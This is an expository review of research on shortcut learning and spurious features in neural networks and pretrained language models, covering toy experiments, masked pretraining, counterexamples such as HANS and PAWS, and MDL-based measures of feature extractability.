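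Qiu and colleagues kept the unlimited supply of examples but made the robust feature hard to learn. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. In one of their tasks, the label is the product of ten entries, and the spurious feature is the product of four others. No linear function can compute either product. Networks with one hidden layer of 100 units learned the four-entry product first, and they learned the ten-entry product later when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Even with a correlation strength of 0.99, the networks eventually learned the robust feature perfectly. When Qiu and colleagues limited the number of training examples, slower learning of the robust feature was accompanied by worse final performance. A network can therefore fail to learn the robust feature if the data or the training time runs out, and 96% accuracy might be a natural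 point to stop training.

A network could also reach full accuracy and still rely on the shortcut, X₁, in most contexts. Chiang's convergence check used the training distribution, in which X₁ always matches the label for the outer values of X₂. When the two-layer networks converged, the average weight on X₁ was still larger than the average weight on X₂, and the outer values must have had smaller weights than the middle ones. So for a typical outer value, switching X₁ would have switched the prediction.

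Whether longer training would remove this reliance depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. For d₂ = 500 and ν = 0.04, scaling that classifier so that its smallest margin is 1 gives these weights:

| Input | Largest Euclidean margin | Largest max-norm margin |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.84 | 0 |
| Outer values of X₂ | 0.16 | 1 |
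| Middle values of X₂ | 1.84 | 1 |

The Euclidean solution gives X₁ a large weight because the 460 outer values then don't each need a large weight. If X₁ were reversed in testing, the classifier would be wrong on all 460. The max-norm solution limits only the largest weight, so small reductions in many weights make no difference, and the weight on X₁ goes to zero.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the max-norm solution, which would help here. But *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites proofs that Adam approaches the Euclidean solution instead if its formula includes a fixed positive stability constant, the small number that Kingma and Ba add to √v to avoid dividing by zero. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that using one example per step instead of the whole dataset can also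 change the solution. The theory therefore doesn't settle which solution Chiang's networks would have approached.

Even when gradient descent converges to a classifier that ignores the spurious feature, it can take extremely long to get there. In the two-number task of Nagarajan and colleagues, the largest-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, but under gradient descent the ratio of the spurious weight to the robust one shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

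### Predictive and available features

X₁ is simpler than X₂ in only some of the usual senses. Each feature separates the classes with one flat boundary, so they tie on the number of linear pieces. They also tie on the number of input positions if we treat the input as two tokens, since each rule reads one token. But each value of X₁ is frequent, and a rule for X₁ needs two weights, while a rule for X₂ needs hundreds. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages, because raising d₂ makes every value of X₂ rarer and adds weights at the same time. Chiang offers simplicity bias only as a possible explanation, which seems right, because the results show a preference for frequent, low-dimensional features but provide little evidence about a preference for simple boundaries.

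The distinction between predictivity and availability describes the task better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) developed this distinction and varied the two separately. They generated pairs of numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, and set how often the sign of each agreed with the label. They gave each number its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor and, in other experiments, less available by first passing it through a random nonlinear network.

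A less predictive feature can still add information, so some use of it is sensible. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did. Networks could favour an 85% predictive shortcut over a 90% predictive core feature if the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Adding layers increased the bias.

They also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using an approximation that assumes little variation within each class. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of the class average from the boundary in standard deviations. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the other feature is 90% predictive, their μ values are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut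 once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other feature's.

In these terms, X₂ is the more predictive feature in Chiang's task and X₁ the more available one. The two studies appear to conflict, because Chiang's networks are all linear, while Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased and proved that linear networks have no availability bias under their assumptions. The apparent conflict arises partly because Hermann and colleagues looked at the decisions of trained models, while Chiang measured how long training took. For example, greater depth increased the bias in the nonlinear networks of Hermann and colleagues but shortened the delay in Chiang's linear ones.

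The rest of the answer seems to be the assumption of little variation, which merges the two features into a single direction. A linear network cannot learn one part of a single direction before another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks without this assumption. With squared loss, the error along each direction of the data shrinks like e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is larger for directions shared by more of the examples. In Chiang's data, λ is about 1/2 for the direction that separates the two values of X₁. When X₂ has 500 values, λ is at most 1/500 for the directions that separate them. Lim and colleagues also found that the features of larger groups keep more influence after training when examples vary within each group. So linear models can have an availability bias when the features occupy separate directions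 and one feature is much more common than the other.

Real text is easier to learn from than Chiang's toy data in one way and harder in another. Chiang's contexts have nothing in common, so a network learns nothing about one from seeing another, whereas real sentences share words, so a model can transfer what it learns. But real tokens are far from equally frequent. The k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, which leaves a long tail of words much rarer than the average. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studied a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one, and found that gradient descent does worse as the vocabulary grows, most of all when word frequencies follow this pattern.

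## Masked pretraining as a protection against spurious tokens

The networks in the toy task started from random weights, but a language model has usually trained on a lot of text before fine-tuning. Chiang argues that one kind of pretraining, masked language modelling, reduces reliance on a spurious token by giving the model an equally simple feature from the context. The experiments support this argument, but the mechanism seems to account for only part of the benefit.

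### A substitute for the spurious token

When a masked language model has to predict a hidden spurious token X₁, it has only the context X₂ to go on, and it outputs a probability for each value that X₁ could have. Chiang calls this list of probabilities Π:

Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

Π is as compact as X₁, with one number for each value X₁ can take. In the toy task, it condenses 500 contexts into two numbers. But a classifier that relies on Π is still using the context, because the model computes Π without seeing X₁.

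Chiang proves that Π carries at least as much information about the label Y as X₁ does, assuming that Π is exact and that the context determines Y.

1. Group the contexts by their value of Π. All contexts in a group give X₁ the same probabilities, so knowing which of them occurred doesn't help to predict X₁. Therefore H(X₁ | Π) = H(X₁ | X₂), where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.
2. So once we know Π, the context has no further information about X₁, or I(X₁; X₂ | Π) = 0.
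3. The label is a function of the context, and applying a function can't add information. Therefore I(X₁; Y | Π) is also 0.
4. This means that H(Y | Π) = H(Y | X₁, Π), which can't exceed H(Y | X₁), because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y).

The third step is more useful than the conclusion because it means that a classifier with access to Π gains nothing from also using the spurious token.

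For the toy task with ν = 0.04 and 500 contexts, we can write Π out in full:

| Contexts | Share of examples | Π | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 230 | 46% | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Middle 40 | 8% | (½, ½) | −1 or +1, equally often |
| Last 230 | 46% | (0, 1) | +1 |

X₁ is wrong in 4% of examples, with no indication of which ones. That leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the label, so X₁ provides 0.76 bits. Π leaves a full bit of uncertainty in the 8% of examples with middle contexts and none in the others, so it provides 0.92 bits. A classifier using either one alone is 96% accurate, because with Π it has to guess on the middle contexts and gets half of them right. Unlike X₁, Π identifies the uncertain cases, but a network still has to learn the 40 middle contexts one by one to get them right.

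### How easy Π is to learn from

A network doesn't necessarily rely more on a more informative feature. X₂ provides a full bit about the label, yet the toy networks learned X₁ first. Chiang therefore also constructs simple classifiers for X₁ and Π to compare how quickly a learner could use each.

The classifier for X₁ counts how often each label occurs with each value of X₁. The classifier for Π does the same with fractional counts. If Π gives a date a probability of 0.7 in some review, that review adds 0.7 to the count for "date" and 0.3 to the count for "no date". To classify a new example, it averages the resulting label estimates, weighted by Π:

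h(y | Π) = Σ P(y | x₁) · Π(x₁), summed over the values x₁

With n training examples, each classifier's expected distance from its final form shrinks at the rate 1/n. The final Π classifier is linear in Π, and its expected loss is no higher than that of the X₁ classifier. On the toy data, the loss is 0.13 bits per example for the Π classifier and 0.24 for the X₁ classifier.

The theorem is about a counting procedure, though, and does not show that gradient descent would do as well. The 1/n rate also leaves out constants that could make one feature slower to learn in practice. Chiang acknowledges that the theorems can't prove a network will use Π, even if it is available.

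It is also uncertain whether Π is available in ordinary fine-tuning. Engineers normally feed in the whole text, with the spurious token visible, and train the model together with a small new layer, instead of giving a classifier the model's token probabilities. Chiang conjectures that the model's internal vectors still contain the information in Π.

Another difficulty is that a masked model learns to predict every token, and some of those predictions can depend on the spurious token. If dates and praise occur together in the pretraining text, the model may use a date to predict the masked word "masterpiece". A classifier that relies on the probability of "masterpiece" would then indirectly rely on the date. Chiang gives an abstract version of this example and leaves the problem open.

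### What the pretraining text has to contain

The proof assumed that the context determines the label, which is often false for real text. Chiang shows that the inequality still holds if the spurious token is related to the label only through the context. There is a stronger result for data in which the label shapes the text, and the token and the rest of the text are independent once we know the label. In that case,

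P(X₁ | X₂) = Σ P(X₁ | y) · P(y | X₂), summed over the labels y

In the hypothetical film reviews, 80% of positive reviews contain a date and no negative ones do. If the independence condition holds, then given the rest of the review, the probability of a date is 0.8 times the probability that the review is positive. A model that predicts the first probability exactly therefore also predicts the second, up to a constant factor. With two classes, the class probability can be recovered from the predicted probability of any token whose frequency differs between them.

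But the model has to learn Π from text in which the date and the opinion are linked. If the dates got into the fine-tuning data by accident, ordinary pretraining text probably has no such link. A model pretrained on it would learn where a date fits grammatically, which has little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. So the theorems offer the least protection against shortcuts that exist only in the fine-tuning data. Chiang suggests that better modelling of such links could explain why it helps to continue pretraining on a task's own text before fine-tuning.

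Π may be inaccurate even with suitable text. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers first learn interactions among a few tokens, and continue to learn interactions among more tokens after their learning of the smaller ones has levelled off. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) also reports evidence of simplicity bias within masked pretraining. An undertrained model might therefore predict a date mainly from the words next to it, without using the opinion in the rest of the review.

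### The toy networks with pretraining

Chiang tested the idea by pretraining the first layer of the toy networks to predict X₁ from X₂, with zeros in place of the X₁ input. Chiang then trained the networks on the labels with both inputs visible. So that X₂ would not have an unfair advantage, Chiang gave X₁ its own path through the first layer, with initial weights as large on average as the pretrained ones.

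The table shows the average number of iterations to full accuracy at ν = 0.04, over 25 runs.

| Contexts (d₂) | Layers | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 691 | 614 |
| 100 | 2 | 945 | 689 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,953 | 857 |
| 50 | 3 | 302 | 249 |
| 100 | 3 | 431 | 275 |
| 500 | 3 | 792 | 431 |

Pretraining helped most when there were many contexts. With 500 contexts and two layers, it cut the number of iterations by more than half. In the control, where X₁ is pure noise, training took 392 iterations without pretraining and 407 with it. After subtracting these baselines, the delay due to the spurious feature fell from 1,561 iterations to 450, or by about 70%. Runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 443 iterations for the pretrained networks.

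The weights changed as the theory predicts. In the pretrained networks, the weights on X₁ stopped growing after a few steps. Once Π accounts for the outer contexts, X₁ has no further use, because it predicts no better than chance in the middle contexts. The weights on the middle contexts then have less influence from X₁ to offset.

The toy runs are a favourable test for the theory because X₁ equals the label in 460 of the 500 contexts, so learning to predict X₁ is almost the same as learning to predict the label. The iteration counts also leave out pretraining. The runs show that a network will use Π when someone has put it in the first layer, which the theorems could not establish, but they provide little evidence about how much of Π a language model learns from ordinary text.

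### BERT with some tokens never hidden

For real text, Chiang used BERT, a masked language model. According to the 2021 version, Chiang reset all layers except the embeddings to random weights to control what the model learned in pretraining. Chiang then pretrained it on each task's training text. The model without pretraining also kept BERT's original embeddings, so it started with some information about words.

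One task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news articles. A model can memorise the names in the training set, so the names act as spurious tokens and the words around them as the robust feature. To make the test harder, Chiang replaced the names in the test articles with names from another dataset. The F1 score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of actual names that the model found.

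The other task was detecting hate speech in tweets. The spurious tokens were words such as "woman", "gay" and "black", which are harmless in themselves but common in hateful tweets. Chiang measured how often a model flagged harmless tweets that contained one of these words.

Chiang compared five masking policies. The first skipped pretraining, and the second was BERT's usual policy of hiding each token with 15% probability. The third never hid the spurious tokens. Because this also reduces the number of hidden tokens, the fourth served as a control by leaving the same number of randomly chosen tokens visible in each sentence. The fifth replaced every spurious token with a placeholder for unknown words and never hid the placeholder. The figures are averages over five runs.

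| Masking policy | F1, original names | F1, unseen names | False positives, identity words | Accuracy, identity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 61.5 | 38.7 | 46.3% | 74.8% |
| Usual masking | 74.2 | 56.5 | 25.1% | 75.8% |
| Random tokens left visible | 72.7 | 56.5 | 25.7% | 75.8% |
| Spurious tokens left visible | 72.9 | 53.2 | 32.5% | 73.7% |
| Spurious tokens replaced | 69.8 | 56.7 | 21.7% | 77.3% |

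Leaving the spurious tokens visible made the model less robust on both tasks, as Chiang predicted, but most of the benefit of pretraining remained. When random tokens were left visible instead, pretraining added 17.8 points of F1 on unseen names, and only 3.3 of those points, about a fifth, depended on sometimes hiding the names. Pretraining improved false positives by 20.6 points, of which 6.8, or a third, depended on sometimes hiding the spurious tokens.

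These shares depend on how we measure the improvement. Pretraining also improved F1 on the original names by 11.2 points, so much of the gain on unseen names probably reflects a generally better model. Pretraining narrowed the gap between original and unseen names from 22.8 points to 16.2, and leaving the names visible widened it again to 19.7. Measured by this gap, the mechanism explains about half of the improvement.

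The placeholder results are hard to reconcile with Π as the main explanation. With the placeholder, the model never learned to predict the spurious tokens from their context, yet it did as well as any other model on unseen names and had the fewest false positives. Modelling Π therefore can't be necessary for robustness. Perhaps a model that always sees the names in pretraining learns to depend on them when it predicts other words, and hiding or removing them weakens this dependence. Chiang notes that the placeholder lowered F1 on the original names, so modelling the names has some value beyond robustness.

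Chiang also built the hate speech training set to produce bias. In preliminary tests on the full dataset, where few hateful tweets contained identity words, a model without pretraining showed little bias. Chiang therefore made a smaller set, keeping only the hateful tweets that contained an identity word and sampling the harmless ones at random in the original proportion. The experiment thus tests pretraining against a severe, artificially created bias, and its results may not apply to milder ones.

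Accuracy on test tweets with identity words also rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%, even though false positives fell by almost half, so the pretrained models almost certainly missed more of the hateful tweets. Some of their apparent robustness may just come from flagging fewer tweets.

Later work has ruled out one competing explanation without confirming Chiang's. *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2023) tests whether pretraining helps because it teaches a model which words are synonyms. The experiment used an artificial language with two words for each meaning. Synonyms occurred in the same contexts in one pretraining corpus but not in the other. Transformers pretrained on either corpus coped better than an unpretrained one when the correlations between meanings changed, and learning the synonyms gave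 no further advantage. Chiang and Yogatama suggest that masking itself may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't isolate Π.

*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) found that masking words whose prediction resembles the final task explains little of the benefit of pretraining. It proposes that random masking teaches the model which words depend on which others. That could make sentence structure easier for the model to use, whether or not the spurious token is masked.

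### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, instead attribute the robustness of pretrained models to the few training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They found that pretrained models learn more from these examples than models trained from scratch do.

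The main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows if it shares most of its words with the first. HANS is a test set designed to make this shortcut fail. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", although all its words appear in that sentence.

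| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Larger models and more pretraining both helped. A model that always used the overlap shortcut would score about 50% on HANS.

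Fewer than one in 500 pairs in MNLI (727 in total) have a second sentence that does not follow from the first even though all its words occur there. Tu and colleagues removed training pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, like the model trained from scratch. Removing equal numbers of random pairs did not have this effect. They conclude that pretraining does not enable models to extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

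Like the exceptions in the toy task, the counterexamples took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth pass. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off could therefore produce a less robust model.

A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. PAWS tests whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing. With 247 similar counterexamples in the training data, pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on it, and the model trained from scratch scored 41%. Tu and colleagues found that PAWS needs more counterexamples because its sentences are longer and more complex. When they trained BERT on several related datasets at once, its PAWS score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, but it rose only to 38.2% when they removed 228 of the counterexamples from the main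 dataset.

This account is compatible with Chiang's theorem, since Π's advantage in the toy task also comes entirely from counterexamples. If X₁ always matched the label, Π and X₁ would carry the same information. At ν = 0.04, Π provides 0.16 bits more than X₁. If counterexamples were as rare as those 727 pairs, the difference would be about 0.02 bits, and a network would gain little from using Π instead of X₁. However, the theorem doesn't directly cover HANS, because word overlap is a relation between two whole sentences and has no single token to mask.

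Research on images also gives reasons for caution. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves that when the training loss in logistic regression has a minimum, the starting weights affect the final weights only in directions in which the training data don't vary. In that case, pretraining can help with new kinds of input but can't remove a bias within the training data. The theorem doesn't apply to Chiang's toy task, where the loss can approach zero but never reaches a minimum. It also concerns the final weights, whereas Chiang measured training time.

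Their experiments agreed with the theorem. When a coloured tint predicted the label in training but not in testing, pretrained image models were hardly more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But fine-tuning on 64 balanced pictures produced a more robust classifier of hair colour than fine-tuning on the full, biased dataset. This fits with Tu and colleagues' emphasis on the fine-tuning data.

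Lim and colleagues found a clearer benefit from pretraining on pictures of dogs and cats in which fur colour was a shortcut. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, while a pretrained one relied more on whether the animal was a dog or a cat. Its pretraining data had included dogs and cats, so the robust feature was already easy to extract before fine-tuning. For text, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that fine-tuned BERT was vulnerable to all seven types of shortcut tested, so masked pretraining is not a general defence.

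### Models that see only the preceding text

Most large language models predict each token from the tokens before it, an objective called causal language modelling. Whether Chiang's argument holds for them depends on where the spurious token is. If a date comes at the end of a review, the model learns to predict it from everything the reviewer wrote. If the date comes first, the model has no preceding text, so its prediction is the same for every review and contains no information about the label. In that case the proof fails at the third step, because the preceding text doesn't determine the label.

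A causal model could even learn the relation in the unhelpful direction. If dates and praise occur together in pretraining, an early date helps the model predict the praise that follows.

In principle, we could still calculate Π from a causal model. For each candidate first token, we would multiply its probability by the probability the model gives to the rest of the review after that token, then rescale the results to add up to 1. But this requires a separate run for each candidate, and the training objective does not directly reward the model for encoding Π in its internal vectors.

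Research on the "reversal curse" suggests that this matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which models learn to predict tokens in one order and fail in another. It found that models trained with common masked objectives have trouble too, so masking doesn't guarantee a good estimate of Π either.

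Recent comparisons of masked and causal pretraining have mostly had other aims. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of masked and causal models trained with the same recipe. The masked models were better at classification, and further training with the opposite objective didn't close the gap. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that causal pretraining followed by masked pretraining works better than masked pretraining alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) notes that such studies have not analysed why switching objectives helps.

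One could test Chiang's argument directly by fine-tuning matched pairs of causal and masked models on the same data, with a spurious token at the beginning of the text in one condition and at the end in the other. If Π is important, the causal models should rely on the token more when it comes first, while its position should matter much less for the masked models. The pretraining text would need to contain the same link between the token and the label, since otherwise neither model could learn a useful Π.

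## A single symbol against sentence structure

A classifier trained on a language model's internal vectors can recover a lot of grammar, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Yet after fine-tuning, the same model often bases its answers on a cruder feature. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the feature a model uses can be predicted from how easy each feature is to extract after pretraining and how many training examples contradict the spurious one.

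### Four groups of examples

In their experiments, one robust feature, which they call the target, fully determines a yes-or-no label. A spurious feature usually occurs together with it. Every example falls into one of four groups:

| Group | Robust feature | Spurious feature | Label | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | present | present | yes | 25% to 50% |
| Neither | absent | absent | no | 25% to 50% |
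| Spurious only | absent | present | no | 0% to 50% |
| Robust only | present | absent | yes | 0% |

The experimenters control the number of spurious-only examples, which serve as counterexamples to the shortcut. A model that answers "yes" whenever it detects the spurious feature gets all of them wrong, so a model's error rate on this group measures how much it relies on the shortcut.

The last row is empty, so the robust feature never occurs alone in training. The rule "yes if both features are present" therefore fits the training data as well as the robust rule does, however many counterexamples there are.

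### Extractability in bits

Lovering and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL) to measure how easy a feature is to extract, following Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.014 bits when p = 0.99, 1 bit when p = 0.5, and 6.6 bits when the classifier is confidently wrong, with p = 0.01.

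Bob has no trained classifier at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label if there are two classes. Alice and Bob then train identical classifiers on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

MDL = n₁ − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. If a classifier can learn the feature from a few examples, all the later blocks are cheap and the total is small.

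Code length can reveal differences that accuracy does not. Voita and Titov trained classifiers on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For comparison, they also assigned every vocabulary word an arbitrary tag and trained classifiers to predict those tags. Accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was longer (302 kilobits against 173). The classifier could memorise the arbitrary tags, but it needed far more data to do so.

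Unlike Voita and Titov, who kept the language model frozen, Lovering and colleagues let all of its weights change. Their version of MDL therefore measures how quickly the whole model learns a feature during fine-tuning, not just how clearly its vectors encode the feature beforehand. They computed MDL(s), for the spurious feature, by training the model to separate spurious-only examples from those with neither feature. They usually computed MDL(t), for the robust feature, by training it to separate examples with both features from spurious-only examples, which differ only in the robust feature. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is the relative extractability, and a value above 1 means the robust feature is easier to extract.

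### Sequences of ten symbols

The cleanest test used artificial sequences of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the symbols one at a time and updates a running memory. It started from random weights and had 200,000 training examples. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2, and the robust feature was one of four rules:

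| Robust feature | Shortened example | MDL(s), kilobits | MDL(t), kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the symbol 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a repeated symbol | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 |
| First symbol equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 |

When the robust feature was the symbol 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data (200 of 200,000 sequences) were counterexamples. When the rule was "first equals last", the network kept relying on the symbol 2 even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. With the harder rules, the networks eventually classified the "both" examples correctly, but not the robust-only ones, as we would expect if they had learned to detect the two features together.

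These results are a very clear case of a network learning a single symbol more easily than a relation between symbols. It's harder to tell why the relation is so difficult. The symbol 1 occurs in about 100,000 training sequences. If the program drew the matching end symbols evenly from the vocabulary, each of the 50,000 symbols would appear as a matching pair only about twice. The difficulty could therefore come from the complexity of the "first equals last" rule or from the rarity of each individual case, the same confound as in Chiang's one-hot task.

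The MDL values for the hard rules also need careful interpretation. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200 kilobits, and two of the codes in the table are longer than that. Lovering and colleagues traced this to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then assigned high probability to wrong labels. The ordering of the four rules is probably right, since it stayed the same when they measured MDL(t) using robust-only examples. But three of the four rules have a relative extractability below 0.003, so the comparison covers one easy rule and three very hard ones. Lovering and colleagues say in the revised version of the paper that more features with a wider spread would have strengthened the result.

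### Twenty grammar tasks

For pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues wrote templates that generate English sentences and fine-tuned each model to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The robust feature was whether the sentence obeyed one of three rules:

- **Subject-verb agreement.** "The girls are playing" is fine and "the girls is playing" is not.
- **Negative polarity.** A word such as "ever" needs a suitable context, often a negative one, as in "no girl ever played".
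- **Filler-gap dependencies.** A verb can lack its object if a word such as "what" supplies it, as in "I know what you recognized".

They paired these rules with spurious features such as particular words, sentence length, tense, and whether nouns were singular. In one dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." Changing "wound" to "wounds" gives a counterexample, because the noun before the verb is still singular but the sentence is ungrammatical.

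This produced 20 datasets of 2,000 training sentences each, with counterexamples at seven rates from 0% to 50%. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (a causal model), T5 (which is pretrained to turn one text into another), and an LSTM whose only pretrained part was its GloVe word vectors. For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model reached an F-score above 0.99.

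The easier the robust feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. In an earlier version of the paper, the rank correlation, which is −1 when two orderings are exactly opposite, was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The final version excludes feature pairs if a model could not learn each feature separately with at least 90% accuracy. Its main measure is the F-score averaged over all rates and test groups, and a positive correlation with this measure supports the hypothesis.

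| Model | Counterexamples needed, earlier version | Counterexamples needed, final version | Average F-score, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.14 |

The result is well supported for BERT and RoBERTa. For GPT-2 it depends on the measure, since the −0.29 for the number of counterexamples needed is not statistically significant, while the 0.73 for the average F-score is. The average F-score may be more sensitive, because the number of counterexamples can take only seven values. The GloVe model could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks.

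T5 fits this explanation less well. In the final version, the difficulty of the robust feature alone predicts T5's average F-score much better (−0.91) than relative extractability does (0.57). This looks more like a model that does poorly on hard grammar, whatever the alternative is, than like competition between two features. T5 also needed more counterexamples than the other models. Lovering and colleagues think this could be an artefact of fine-tuning, because they attached a linear classifier to a model pretrained to produce text.

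### Words are not always the easy option

The MDL values for BERT show that a feature based on particular words is not always easier than grammar. In each row below, the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a word from a chosen set.

| Grammatical rule | MDL(s), words | MDL(t), grammar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple sentences | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |
| Agreement, nested sentences | 12 | 181 | 0.07 |
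| Negative polarity | 46 | 225 | 0.20 |
| Filler-gap, simple sentences | 297 | 223 | 1.33 |
| Filler-gap, harder sentences | 313 | 292 | 1.07 |

In the agreement tasks, the words were far easier to learn than the grammar, but in the filler-gap tasks they were slightly harder. Grammar was much easier for BERT than for GPT-2 in some cases. For example, agreement in simple sentences with the word feature took BERT 150 bits and GPT-2 629. So two models fine-tuned on the same data can differ in which feature is simple.

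The paper's most encouraging finding is that models used the robust feature without any counterexamples when it was clearly easier to extract than the spurious one. The two features always occurred together in training and either would have given perfect accuracy, so the data favored neither. This is consistent with the slab experiments, in which networks always relied on the linear feature rather than the slabs. In both cases the models used the easier feature, but here pretraining had made the robust feature easier.

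### A correlation, not yet a cause

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a task, such as parsing sentences, that makes one feature easier to extract, and then checking whether fine-tuning on the original data gives a different result. They did not run this experiment.

The measure is also slightly circular. MDL measures how quickly a model learns a feature when fine-tuned on it alone, and the experiment tests whether the model learns that feature when fine-tuned on it together with another. It would be surprising if the two were unrelated. The correlation is still useful because MDL can be computed before the main training run, but it reveals less about the model's frozen vectors than the word "extractability" implies.

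The grammar tests were also limited because they had no robust-only sentences, which in some cases were impossible to write. A correct use of "ever" requires a licensing word such as "no", so if "no" is part of the spurious feature, the robust and spurious features are hard to separate. A high score on these tests therefore shows that a model no longer relied on the spurious feature alone, but the model might still have required both features.

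Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did include robust-only examples in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, and their results suggest that this worry is justified. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to generate text that earns a high reward. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the robust feature was present in the prompt and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the robust feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the review, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

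As in the earlier work, relative extractability predicted which feature the model used when there were no counterexamples. Three tasks with progressively harder robust features needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples before the model did well on spurious-only prompts. But on robust-only prompts, more counterexamples clearly helped only in the rating task. In most of the others, Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned a separate response to each combination of features it had seen, or simply the wrong feature. In the hardest task, a high rate of counterexamples seems to have taught it to write negative text whatever the prompt. (They also discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that more or less worked.)

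### Counterexamples in less artificial data

The same idea helps to explain why a few hundred counterexamples improved BERT's accuracy on HANS but not on PAWS. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test set. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but they reached only about 90% on PAWS, even with the full training set. Tu and colleagues did not compute MDL, but it is roughly a sum over learning curves like these, so the robust feature in PAWS is almost certainly harder to extract than the one in HANS.

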